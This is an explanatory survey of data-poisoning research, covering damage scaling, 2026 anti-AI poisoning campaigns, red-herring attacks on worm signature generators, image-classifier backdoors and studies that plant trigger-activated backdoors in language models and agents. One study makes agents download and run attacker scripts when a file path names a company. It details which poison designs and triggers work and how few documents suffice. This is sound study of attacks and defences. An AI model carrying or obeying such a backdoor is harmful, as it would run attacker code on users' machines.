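Researchers often measure the general quality of a base model by its perplexity on text it was not trained on. They average the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token, then take the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Researchers can use perplexity to measure how damage grows with the amount of poison, although there is no threshold beyond which a model becomes useless.

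### How damage grows with the poison rate

In September 2026, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this relationship. They write ε for the poison rate, measured in tokens, and define the damage as

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

with both models tested on clean text. A value of 0.05 means that poisoning raised perplexity by 5 per cent.

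They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text and inserted poisoned conversations at random places. In each conversation, the user's message contained a fixed trigger. The answer was gibberish in one set of experiments and French in the other, where the poison was meant to teach the model to switch languages. Every poisoned model had a clean twin of the same design, trained on the same number of tokens. For both kinds of poison, perplexity on clean text rose with the poison rate, approximately following a power law:

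Δ ≈ C εᵃ

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage fades as the poison gets rarer. If a is 1, a hundredth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage, and if a is 2, it does a ten-thousandth. In these experiments a was generally not a whole number, and it changed during training.

At the end of the planned training on gibberish, both a and C were higher in the larger models. A higher C means more damage at high poison rates, but a higher a means the damage falls faster as the rate drops. It is therefore hard to tell from these trends alone whether larger models would be more fragile at the low rates an outsider could reach.

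The fractional exponent surprised Halder and colleagues because a simple argument gives an exponent of exactly 2. In this argument, the loss on clean text is like a bowl with the clean model at the bottom. Poison pushes the model sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and the bowl's height rises with the square of that distance, so the damage should be proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds, except in special cases, whenever the loss is sufficiently smooth and the clean model sits at a proper minimum. Since the exponent they found is fractional, some part of this argument must be wrong for real models.

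### Rare examples and two exponents

Halder and colleagues suggest that rare examples are the cause. To show how, they built a simplified learner that they could analyse exactly. It estimates P numbers from D training examples, each of which carries information about only one of the numbers. A few examples are far larger than the rest. The probability that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a lower q means more extreme examples.

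The learner caps the influence of any single example at τ. Raising the cap preserves more of the information in the rare large examples but lets a poisoned example do more harm. The cap that best balances these effects depends on the poison rate, and this dependence produces the fractional exponent.

The size of the exponent depends on how much data the learner has for each number. When data is scarce, each number has only a few clean examples, and a single poisoned one can overwhelm them. It causes a squared error of order τ², but only for the small fraction of numbers that happen to receive poison. That fraction is proportional to ε, so for some constants K and M,

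damage ≈ K τ^(−q) + M ε τ²

The first term is the information lost to the cap and the second is the harm from the poison. Choosing the best τ gives damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

When data is ample, every number receives many clean examples and some poisoned ones. The clean examples dilute the poison, so each estimate shifts by only about ετ. With constants A and B,

damage ≈ (A τ^(−(q−1)) + B ε τ)²

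and the best τ gives damage proportional to ε^(2−2/q). The table shows what the two formulas imply if a defender removes 99 per cent of the poison.

| q | Exponent, scarce data | Exponent, ample data | Damage remaining, scarce data | Damage remaining, ample data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 14% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 4.6% | 0.1% |

Simulations with q between 1.5 and 4 matched the predicted exponents. For q below about 1.24, the scarce-data exponent becomes the larger of the two.

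The step from this learner to a language model is more speculative. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a time T has an effect similar to the cap. Training quickly settles the combinations of parameters that affect the loss strongly, and takes much longer over those that affect it weakly. As training goes on, the remaining error on clean text shrinks in proportion to T^(−β), while the influence of the poison grows in proportion to T^γ. When the two effects balance, the exponent is

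a = 2β / (β + γ)

which lies between 1 and 2 if the clean error shrinks faster than the poison's influence grows. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters support one assumption behind this, that very weak combinations are common. But the argument also assumes that the training runs lasted about as long as it takes to reach the balance. Halder and colleagues say that the connection to language models still has to be established.

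The experiments also have limits. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than researchers who study backdoors, because they wanted to measure overall damage. Every poisoned conversation contained a trigger, but the test text did not. A model could learn to produce gibberish only after the trigger, which would protect its ordinary predictions, so poison without a trigger might do more harm. Some of the measured damage may also come from training on less clean text. A poisoned model trained on the same number of tokens as a clean model sees less clean text, and that alone would make it slightly worse.

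### The public campaigns of 2026

People who want to damage AI models in general have begun to organise openly. The best-known project, Poison Fountain, started in January 2026. On its website, quoted in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says it intends to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It offers website owners links to poisoned data to hide in their pages, where the crawlers that collect web pages for AI developers may find them. An unnamed member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

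The organisers promise a "practically endless stream" of such data, but much of it may never reach a training set. Landymore notes that nobody yet knows how many websites will take part or whether AI companies can easily filter out the material.

According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project drew on research showing that a small amount of malicious data can significantly impair a model. In the best-known result of this kind, a backdoor makes the model produce gibberish only when a trigger appears. That result does not show that the same amount of poison would harm a model's ordinary answers.

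Forum owners can take part by installing *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin that adds links to the poisoned material and hides them from human visitors. By default, it also lists the linked pages in robots.txt, which specifies the parts of a site that crawlers should avoid, so crawlers that obey the file never collect the poison. This makes the plugin more of a penalty for crawlers that ignore robots.txt than an attack on every developer. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes a tool with a similar purpose, Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages and can feed them gibberish.

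TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes the wider movement as hoping to make future models so unreliable that people lose patience with them. The dictionary attack relied on the same reaction from SpamBayes users.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members post absurd falsehoods for AI systems to pick up. For a while, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary displayed one of them, that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June. The summary has apparently been corrected, and Reddit has left the group alone because it considers the posts obvious satire. The false summary is the most visible success so far of this kind of poisoning, but it probably had nothing to do with training, since a search summary can draw on pages found at the time of the search. It is therefore no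 evidence that the posts changed a trained model.

The same confusion occurs in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, which quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is much too fast for them to have been pretrained on the page, so they almost certainly looked it up when someone asked. Deleting the page would probably end the effect, whereas poison in a trained model stays until the developer trains it out or replaces the model.

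None of these accounts measures how a model trained with the campaigners' data differs from one trained without it. One commenter in *Poison Fountain*, an online discussion of the project, doubted that the project would matter much, because many recent improvements came from reinforcement learning and better ways of running models, which poisoned web text would not affect. This argument is only partly convincing, since reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. For code, though, developers can reward a model for writing programs that pass tests, which should undo some of what it has learned from buggy examples.

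### Why broad damage is difficult

On present evidence, an outsider would find it much harder to ruin a large language model than to ruin SpamBayes, mainly because the attack would require far more text. A language model's training objective is a sum over tokens, so a web page's influence depends roughly on its length, and no page can match a dictionary email, which changed tens of thousands of SpamBayes's word scores. To supply 1 per cent of a collection of 22 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 220 million pages of 1,000 tokens each to survive filtering.

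Smaller amounts of poison would probably do little general damage, even if the exponent is low. Suppose that a poison rate of 1 per cent raised perplexity by 5 per cent, and that an attacker managed only a thousandth of that rate. Perplexity would rise by 0.005 per cent with an exponent of 1, or by about 0.16 per cent with an exponent of 0.5.

Damage serious enough to drive users away would also be easy to notice. A SpamBayes owner might retrain the filter every week without testing it, but the developer of a large model can test it before release and keep offering the previous version if the new one is worse. Slight damage is harder to detect. Halder and colleagues could measure it only because they had trained a matching model without the poison for every poisoned one, which would be far too expensive for a developer of large models. Without that comparison, a small loss from poison looks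 like the effect of ordinary bad data.

Buggy code may also be a better poison than gibberish. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web pages before training removed nearly all gibberish, but a rewriting program could easily preserve a subtle bug. The most useful test would be to train two models on the same data, except for a realistic amount of buggy code in one, give both the usual later training, and compare how well they program. A clear difference would be strong evidence that broad damage is easier to cause than it now seems.

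The scarce-data exponents also call for caution, because Halder and colleagues warn that the power law they observed may not hold at very low poison rates, where a different exponent could apply. Some subjects, such as a little-used programming language or a human language with few speakers, may also have so little clean text that a modest number of poisoned pages would make up a large share of the text on that subject. An attacker could then make the model useless for that subject alone, much as the focused attack blocked a single bid, while hardly changing the model's average perplexity on clean text.

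## Poison with one chosen effect

An attacker who wants one particular effect can leave the rest of the system working. A worm's author, for instance, only needs to make a signature generator produce signatures that miss the worm. This is an integrity attack, like the chaff attack on the PCA detector.

### Red herrings

The conjunction signatures Newsome and colleagues designed for Polygraph match only traffic that contains every string shared by all the samples. But Polygraph cannot distinguish shared strings the worm needs from those its author merely added. A year later, Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Thwarting Signature Learning by Training Maliciously* how an author could exploit this with red herrings, useless strings that appear in the first copies of the worm and are missing from later ones.

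Suppose a worm needs fragments A and B, and its author adds the useless strings X, Y and Z. Every early sample contains all five, so the signature requires all five. The author then releases copies without Z, which work just as well but no longer match the signature. Eventually the defender catches one by slower means, such as monitoring a server under attack, and adds it to the suspicious pool. Z is now missing from one sample, so Polygraph drops it from the signature, and the author then leaves out Y.

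| Samples in the pool | Signature requires | New copies contain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABXYZ | A, B, X, Y, Z | ABXY | Missed |
| ABXYZ, ABXY | A, B, X, Y | ABX | Missed |
| ABXYZ, ABXY, ABX | A, B, X | AB | Missed |
| ABXYZ, ABXY, ABX, AB | A, B | AB | Blocked |

The defender wins in the end only by keeping the old samples, because a generator that learned from only the latest ones would keep accepting new red herrings forever.

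Newsome and colleagues used 400 two-byte red herrings in their experiments. These took up no extra room, because the exploit already required 800 bytes of padding. If the attacker leaves them out one at a time, the signature misses every new copy until the defender has collected 400 samples. The attacker has to notice when a new signature comes into use, but reacting late does the attack little harm.

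A simpler version needs no such feedback. Each copy of the worm includes each of m red herrings with probability p. After s samples, about m × p^s of the strings have appeared in every sample by chance, and the signature requires them all. A new copy gets through unless it happens to contain every one of these, so

miss rate = 1 − p^(m × p^s)

With 400 red herrings and p at 0.995, the signature misses 85 per cent of new copies after 10 samples, 70 per cent after 100 and 15 per cent after 500. A higher p puts more useless strings into the signature, but it also makes new copies more likely to contain them. The best p is e^(−1/s), where s is the number of samples the defender will have, so the attacker has to guess s. When Newsome and colleagues ran this attack on Polygraph, the miss rates they measured matched the formula.

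They also simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers while a defender watched 1,000 addresses. They assumed, in the defender's favour, that it recognised every sample and updated the signature everywhere at once. A worm that only scrambled its code infected 4,990 computers, about 0.5 per cent, before the defender had the five samples needed for a correct signature. A worm that dropped its red herrings one by one infected 330,000, or 33 per cent. The random version, with p at 0.999, infected 305,000.

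Generators whose signatures required fewer strings were harder to fool. Hamsa, another signature generator of the time, stops adding strings to a signature once the signature causes few enough false positives. With 400 red herrings and p at 0.995, Hamsa missed only 5 per cent of copies after 100 samples, while Polygraph missed 70 per cent. Red herrings did not work against Polygraph's Bayes signatures, because an extra suspicious string can only raise a worm's score.

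Newsome and colleagues found a different way to attack the Bayes signatures. The attacker takes strings from an uncommon type of legitimate request and puts only some of them in each copy of the worm. A legitimate request that contains all of these strings then scores higher than the worm. The defender has to choose between blocking such requests and letting the worm through, and collecting more samples does not help.

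### Deliberate noise

Perdisci and colleagues described a worm that achieves a similar result by sending fake samples, or decoys, alongside its own copies. If the worm sends one decoy with each copy, half of the suspicious pool is fake. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with a pool containing 80 per cent noise, but they were considering innocent traffic that got in by accident.

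To group similar samples, Polygraph starts with each sample in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose shared strings would cause the fewest false positives. Innocent samples share with a worm only strings that are common in ordinary traffic, so they stay apart from it. But a decoy shares random strings with the one copy it accompanies, and these are longer and rarer than the fragments found in all copies of the worm. Polygraph therefore tends to pair each copy with its own decoy, and the resulting signatures match no later copies.

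This does not work against a Bayes signature, which uses only strings that occur in a sizeable share of the pool. The decoys therefore also contain overlapping pieces of a phrase that occurs in, say, a tenth of legitimate requests. Any legitimate request with the whole phrase gets the score of every piece and can score higher than the worm. In one experiment with one decoy per copy of the worm, a threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocked 11.74 per cent of legitimate requests. Any higher threshold missed every copy.

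Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version. They ran 45 trials with one pair of phrases and 20 with another. They counted a conjunction or subsequence signature as defeated if it did not match the worm, and a Bayes signature as defeated if it caught the worm but also blocked more than 1 per cent of harmless requests. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

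| Signature type | First phrases, 50% fake | First phrases, 67% fake | Second phrases, 50% fake | Second phrases, 67% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

When half the pool was fake, the attack often failed. A defender who used all three types of signature would still have had at least one useful signature in 56 per cent of the first set of trials and 80 per cent of the second. But a pool with 50 per cent well-designed noise did more harm than Polygraph's designers had expected from one with 80 per cent accidental noise, so the share of fake samples is a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows what they contain.

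### The trigger

Two papers from 2017 describe attacks on image classifiers that take effect when an image contains a particular feature, called a trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers people who pay someone else to train a neural network or who download one already trained. A dishonest trainer can supply a network that does well on the customer's test images but misclassifies any image containing the trigger.

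In one experiment, the network classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign had a certain sticker on it. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1 per cent. Gu and colleagues then took a backdoored network that recognised American signs and retrained it to recognise Swedish ones. The retrained network still performed 25 per cent worse on average when the trigger was present. This was an early indication that a backdoor can survive later training for a different task.

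This trainer has far more power than the outsiders in the detector research, and can even set the network's parameters by hand. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a weaker attacker, who can only add a few labelled examples and knows neither the model nor the rest of its training data. They had in mind an insider on the team that collects the data.

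Chen and colleagues attacked face recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images. With around 50 poisoned images, they planted a visual pattern as a trigger, and the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The trigger could also be a real object. In their example, the system identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as a person the attacker chose, while a different pair has no effect.

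Red herrings and triggers both work because a learner can pick up any feature that regularly accompanies a label, whether or not the feature matters. Polygraph learns that a worm must contain a certain string, so a worm without the string gets through. A backdoored face recognition system learns to associate a certain pair of glasses with a certain person, so it identifies someone else wearing them as that person.

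This difference makes a backdoor harder to notice. A poisoned signature misses any copy of the worm without the red herrings, so a defender who tests it on such a copy will discover the problem. Someone who tests a backdoored classifier without knowing the trigger will see only normal results. A backdoor also lasts longer. Each missed worm that the defender catches helps to remove a red herring, but using a backdoor does not weaken it, because a finished classifier is no longer being trained. But the attacker has to get the trigger into the input.

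### What the trigger added to the taxonomy

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined an integrity attack by the intrusions it lets through, without requiring the system to behave normally otherwise. With a backdoor, the attacker also wants the system to behave normally on all other inputs. Gu and colleagues explicitly state that the network must meet the customer's accuracy requirement on test data the attacker has never seen.

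Backdoors weaken a defence that Barreno and colleagues proposed, which was to test a retrained detector on known intrusions and variants of them, and to suspect an attack if it missed unusually many. A backdoored detector could pass this test if none of the test items contained the trigger.

A trigger also lets the attacker choose the intrusion after training, whereas a targeted integrity attack of the 2006 kind requires that choice beforehand.

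The older framework could describe backdoors with little change, although its taxonomy had no name for them. In the formal model that Barreno and colleagues published in 2010, the attacker chooses both how to influence the training data and which inputs to send afterwards. They used it to describe red herrings, where the training samples contain extra features that the later samples lack. A backdoor fits the same model, but differs from a red herring in that the later inputs also contain the extra feature.

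Matsuoka (2026) notes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that, in systems built on language models, the trigger can depend on retrieved documents, stored memory or the surrounding software, as well as the user's message. The trigger may be a rare phrase, a combination of ordinary topics, a date, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. There are too many possibilities to test them all. Testing a model in a chat window also reveals little about how it will behave with other tools and permissions.

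### Backdoors in language models before 2026

Researchers have planted backdoors in language models through instruction examples, human ratings and the memory that some systems keep between tasks, but outsiders cannot always access these. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors survived clean safety training, but they had deliberately fine-tuned the backdoors into their models.

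In the same year, Zhang and colleagues studied a more accessible route, poisoning a small fraction of a model's pretraining text with imitation conversations that showed the desired response. They found that the planted behaviours survived clean instruction tuning and preference training. The models were chatbots, so the backdoor could only change what they wrote.

### The agent study of October 2026

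*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* extends this work to agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so a model that has memorised one fixed command can carry out new instructions without further training.

The attacker in this study can only add documents to the pretraining text, up to 0.1 per cent of its tokens. They do not know the model's design, the format of its conversations or the developer's plans for later training. The researchers assume that the documents get into the collection and are placed randomly in it.

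They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, following the design of Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained each model for one pass over 100 billion tokens of web text. At the highest poison rate, about 100 million of these tokens were poison, which another language model had generated in various styles on thousands of technical topics.

The poison came in two designs, demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. They used 32 public conversation formats, none of which matched the finished model's own. Declarations were ordinary technical documents that stated as fact that the trigger called for the command.

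There were also two types of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of characters that does not occur in normal text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the company name Anthropic. Users at that company might include such a path in a request without the attacker's help.

After pretraining, each model went through three stages of clean training. Instruction tuning used about 128,500 examples, half of them about command-line work, plus about 15,000 safety examples. Direct preference optimization used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Finally, reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. The researchers ran the whole process three times for each combination of model size, trigger and design.

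### Success in one attempt and in thirty-two

The researchers tested each trigger with about 1,000 new requests and had the model answer each one 32 times. Their main measure counts a request as a success if the command appears in at least one of the 32 answers. The appendix gives the share of individual answers that contained the command. The table shows both measures for the largest model with declarations at a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, averaged over the three runs.

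| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, any of 32 answers | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary, single answer | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare, any of 32 answers | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare, single answer | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

A single answer to a request with the ordinary trigger contained the command 50.9 per cent of the time, so the headline figure of 92.7 per cent is not the rate at which the agent obeyed the trigger. The researchers prefer the higher figure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That makes sense for an attacker who can reach many users, but the lower figure is the better estimate for one user making one request.

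With the rare trigger, the attack succeeded mostly on a small share of the requests. If every answer had an independent 1.8 per cent chance of containing the command, about 44 per cent of requests would produce it at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5 per cent did, so most requests seem to have had almost no chance of producing it.

Smaller models were less affected, although all three sizes were trained on the same amount of poison. With the ordinary trigger, the final rate of producing the command at least once in 32 answers was 51.9 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. The rates for single answers were 10.9 and 0.7 per cent. However, results varied widely between repeated runs. The three 1.7-billion-parameter models had the same poison rate and training process, but ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent on the 32-answer measure.

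All these tests counted commands in the model's answers without running them. Another language model checked a sample of the commands from models trained on declarations and judged that 98.5 per cent of those with the ordinary trigger and 93.7 per cent of those with the rare one would have worked as written.

### Declarations and demonstrations

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the largest model, after all the clean training, declarations scored 92.7 per cent on the 32-answer measure with the ordinary trigger and 10.5 per cent with the rare one, while demonstrations scored 3.2 and 0.0 per cent. Declarations are also harder to filter out, because they have no conversation format for a filter to detect.

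The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations can easily overwrite, while declarations teach a belief that the model can apply in any format. They cite earlier work in which models acted on facts that training documents merely stated. The explanation is plausible, but the results do not establish it. Demonstrations scored close to zero even before clean training began, so they may never have taught the behaviour properly. The declarations also came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so greater variety may account for part of the gap.

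Graf and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite, because their poison left no effect after instruction tuning when it read like ordinary prose. But that poison praised one brand over another rather than stating a rule for what to do in a certain situation. Prose may therefore work as poison for some behaviours and not for others.

### Ordinary and rare triggers

The ordinary trigger worked about as well with file paths that had never appeared in the poison. After instruction tuning, the largest model produced the command at least once for 92.0 per cent of requests with new paths and 92.2 per cent of those with paths from the poison, so it had not simply memorised a list of paths.

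The ordinary trigger's large advantage over the rare one is harder to interpret because the researchers tested the two with different requests. Requests with the ordinary trigger asked for help setting up software or machines, where downloading and running a script could be a reasonable step. Requests with the rare trigger were for unrelated tasks, such as checking files and logs, and the researchers excluded downloads and installations from them. The difference in requests may therefore explain part of the advantage.

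### Controls and ordinary performance

Models that went through the same process without poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present, which is strong evidence that the poison caused the behaviour. After clean training, the poisoned models never produced the command in response to a standard set of 300 command-line requests without a trigger. When the rare-trigger tasks were repeated without the trigger, at most 0.06 per cent of the answers contained the command.

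They report no equivalent comparison for the ordinary trigger. That comparison would use the same setup requests with another company's name in the file path. Without it, it is unclear how much the behaviour depends on the name and how much on the kind of request. If other companies' paths also produced the command, the backdoor would affect more people than intended but would also be easier to discover by accident.

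The poison had no visible effect on the models' general ability. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one. After all the training, the models poisoned with declarations began with the right command in 67.2 per cent of ordinary command-line tasks and matched the whole reference answer in 11.5 per cent, compared with 64.6 and 11.9 per cent for the clean model. A developer who looked only at these scores would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

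### Why clean training leaves the backdoor in place

Instruction tuning on clean data made the backdoor much more visible. Before this stage, the model had not learned the conversation format used in the tests, so it rarely produced any proper command. Instruction tuning taught it to respond to requests, and the planted behaviour appeared along with the useful ones. Preference training then changed the backdoor's success rate very little, and reinforcement learning lowered it modestly in some cases.

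The simplest explanation for the backdoor's survival is that the trigger never appeared in the clean data. Training mainly changes how a model responds to inputs like those in its training data, so data without the trigger gives the model no signal that its response to the trigger is wrong. Polygraph's defender had an advantage because every new worm sample without a red herring was direct evidence that the worm could work without it.

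This explanation is probably incomplete. Graf and colleagues' instruction tuning data presumably contained little about Citroën or Renault, yet the tuning removed most of the preference they had planted. Their largest model was close in size to the 1.7-billion-parameter agent, and their highest poison rate was close to the agent's. The different outcomes may therefore depend on what the poison taught. A model may retain a rule tied to a distinctive trigger more easily than a slight preference that affects its answers to ordinary questions. A good test would be to give models with each type of poison the same clean training.

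The agent study's clean training was also fairly light, with reinforcement learning on only 200 tasks and no midtraining. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether poison would persist through midtraining in the same way. They expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they are extrapolating from models of up to 4 billion parameters.

The planted behaviour was also as simple as possible, a fixed command that the model could memorise. An attacker might prefer an agent that writes subtly insecure code suited to each project, which would require the model to generalise. The study does not show that pretraining poison could plant such behaviour as durably.

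Since the command does no harm until the agent issues it, the researchers recommend checking the agent's actions as well as its training data. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures work even if the developer doesn't know the trigger. In 2006, Newsome and colleagues similarly recommended watching the program under attack to find which of a worm's bytes caused the break-in, because a red herring has no effect on whether the worm works.

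## How much poison is needed

The agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* learned from about 100 million poisoned tokens, or 0.1 per cent of their pretraining text. The mathematics of the detector research suggested that an attack must poison a fixed share of the training data. If so, the attacker's work grows with the training set, and poisoning 0.1 per cent of 22 trillion tokens would take 22 billion poisoned tokens. If an attack instead needs only a fixed amount of poison, collecting more clean data doesn't protect the developer. It may even help the attacker, because a larger collection takes in more of the web.

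### Three early bounds

The oldest result is a theorem that Kearns and Li published in 1993 and Barreno and colleagues summarise. It concerns a program that learns to classify inputs while an attacker controls a share β of its training examples. If the program has to keep its error rate down to ε, then in general

β < ε / (1 + ε)

Here ε is an error rate, not the poison rate.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose two possible rules agree on everything except one kind of input, which makes up a share ε of normal inputs. The attacker submits that input with the wrong label. Correctly labelled copies make up (1 − β)ε of the training data, and wrongly labelled ones make up β. When these shares are equal, the learner has no basis for choosing between the rules, and solving β = (1 − β)ε gives the limit in the theorem. For an error rate of 1 per cent, the attacker needs 0.99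 per cent of the data, and for 10 per cent, 9.1 per cent. This amounts to ε poisoned examples for every clean one. The theorem limits what a learner can withstand in the worst case, but does not guarantee that a smaller share is harmless.

For the centroid detector, researchers could calculate the least an attacker has to do. Nelson and Joseph worked this out for a detector that keeps every point it accepts, and Barreno and colleagues included the result in their 2006 paper. The ball starts with N clean points, and the attacker then supplies every new point, always placing it on the edge of the ball in the direction of the target. The kth attack point moves the centre by about 1/(N + k) of a radius. After M points, the displacement D, measured in radii, is

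D = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M) ≤ ln(1 + M/N)

and rearranging this gives

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 10,000 clean points, an attacker needs about 1,050 attack points to move the centre by a tenth of a radius, about 17,200 to move it a full radius, and about 191,000 to move it three radii. The number rises so steeply because the attacker's own points make the centre harder to move. Barreno and colleagues add that a tightly fitting ball is safer, because the same distance is then more radii.

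A detector that forgets old points loses this protection, and an attacker who supplies all its traffic can move the centre any distance. Kloft and Laskov showed that honest traffic restores a limit. They assumed that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν, and that the detector always gives a new point weight 1/n. An attack point lies one radius ahead of the centre and moves it forward by 1/n. Honest points lie, on average, at the original centre, D radii behind, so each moves it back by D/n. Together,

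expected new D = D + ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n

The backward pull grows with D while the forward push stays the same, so the two balance when D = ν/(1 − ν). On average, a centre that starts at zero never passes that point.

| Attacker's share of the data | Largest expected displacement, in radii | Farthest point the ball then covers, in radii from the original centre |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 1.053 |
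| 20% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

If the attacker must move the centre further than this to reach the target, the attack fails however long it lasts. (Kloft and Laskov's text reverses this inequality, but their formula and graphs make the correct direction clear.) In a simulation with a 5 per cent share and 500,000 steps, the centre followed the predicted curve closely.

This calculation assumes that the detector accepts all honest points, even after the ball has moved. Kloft and Laskov also analysed a detector that rejects honest points outside the ball and returns to a safe state if it rejects more than a set share of them. If the attacker supplies 5 per cent of the points and the limit on rejected honest points is 1 per cent, the largest expected displacement rises only from 0.053 to 0.063.

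Solving their result for the attacker's share gives a minimum of D/(1 + D), the same form as Kearns and Li's limit. Both mark the point where poisoned examples balance the clean examples that oppose them. In all three results, doubling the clean data doubles the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs.

### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on language models by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed as the training set grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion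 tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack trained models to write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To measure success, the researchers had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably garbled.

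With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with an increase in perplexity of more than 200. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at a similar stage of training, once they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

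The study tested only three counts, so it cannot show that the number of poisoned documents needed is exactly constant. The minimum could be just above 100 for one model and just below 250 for another, so it could have doubled across the range of model sizes undetected. Still, if poisoning took a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

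### Changing only the clean data

In most of these runs, the model and the training set grew together. Larger models learn more from each example, so their size might have offset the dilution of the poison by clean data. To test this, the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models were each trained on amounts of clean data spanning a fourfold range, and the results were again similar.

Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers also published intermediate versions. They resumed its pretraining with poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also started from versions about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through pretraining. When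 they held constant the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, four batches containing only poisoned examples were enough in every case.

The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a large part of a batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of updates that include poison matters as well as the number of poisoned examples. An outsider's documents would rarely land in the same batch, so this effect should make little difference to a real attack.

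The amount of clean data varied most in the fine-tuning experiments. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to obey harmful requests only if they came with a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. The outcome still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. In a similar test, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to German in more than 80 per cent of cases after training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

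In a curve fitted to the Llama results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By that curve, a hundredfold increase in data requires about three more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same results. The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. In small datasets, lowering the rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from 20 to 90.

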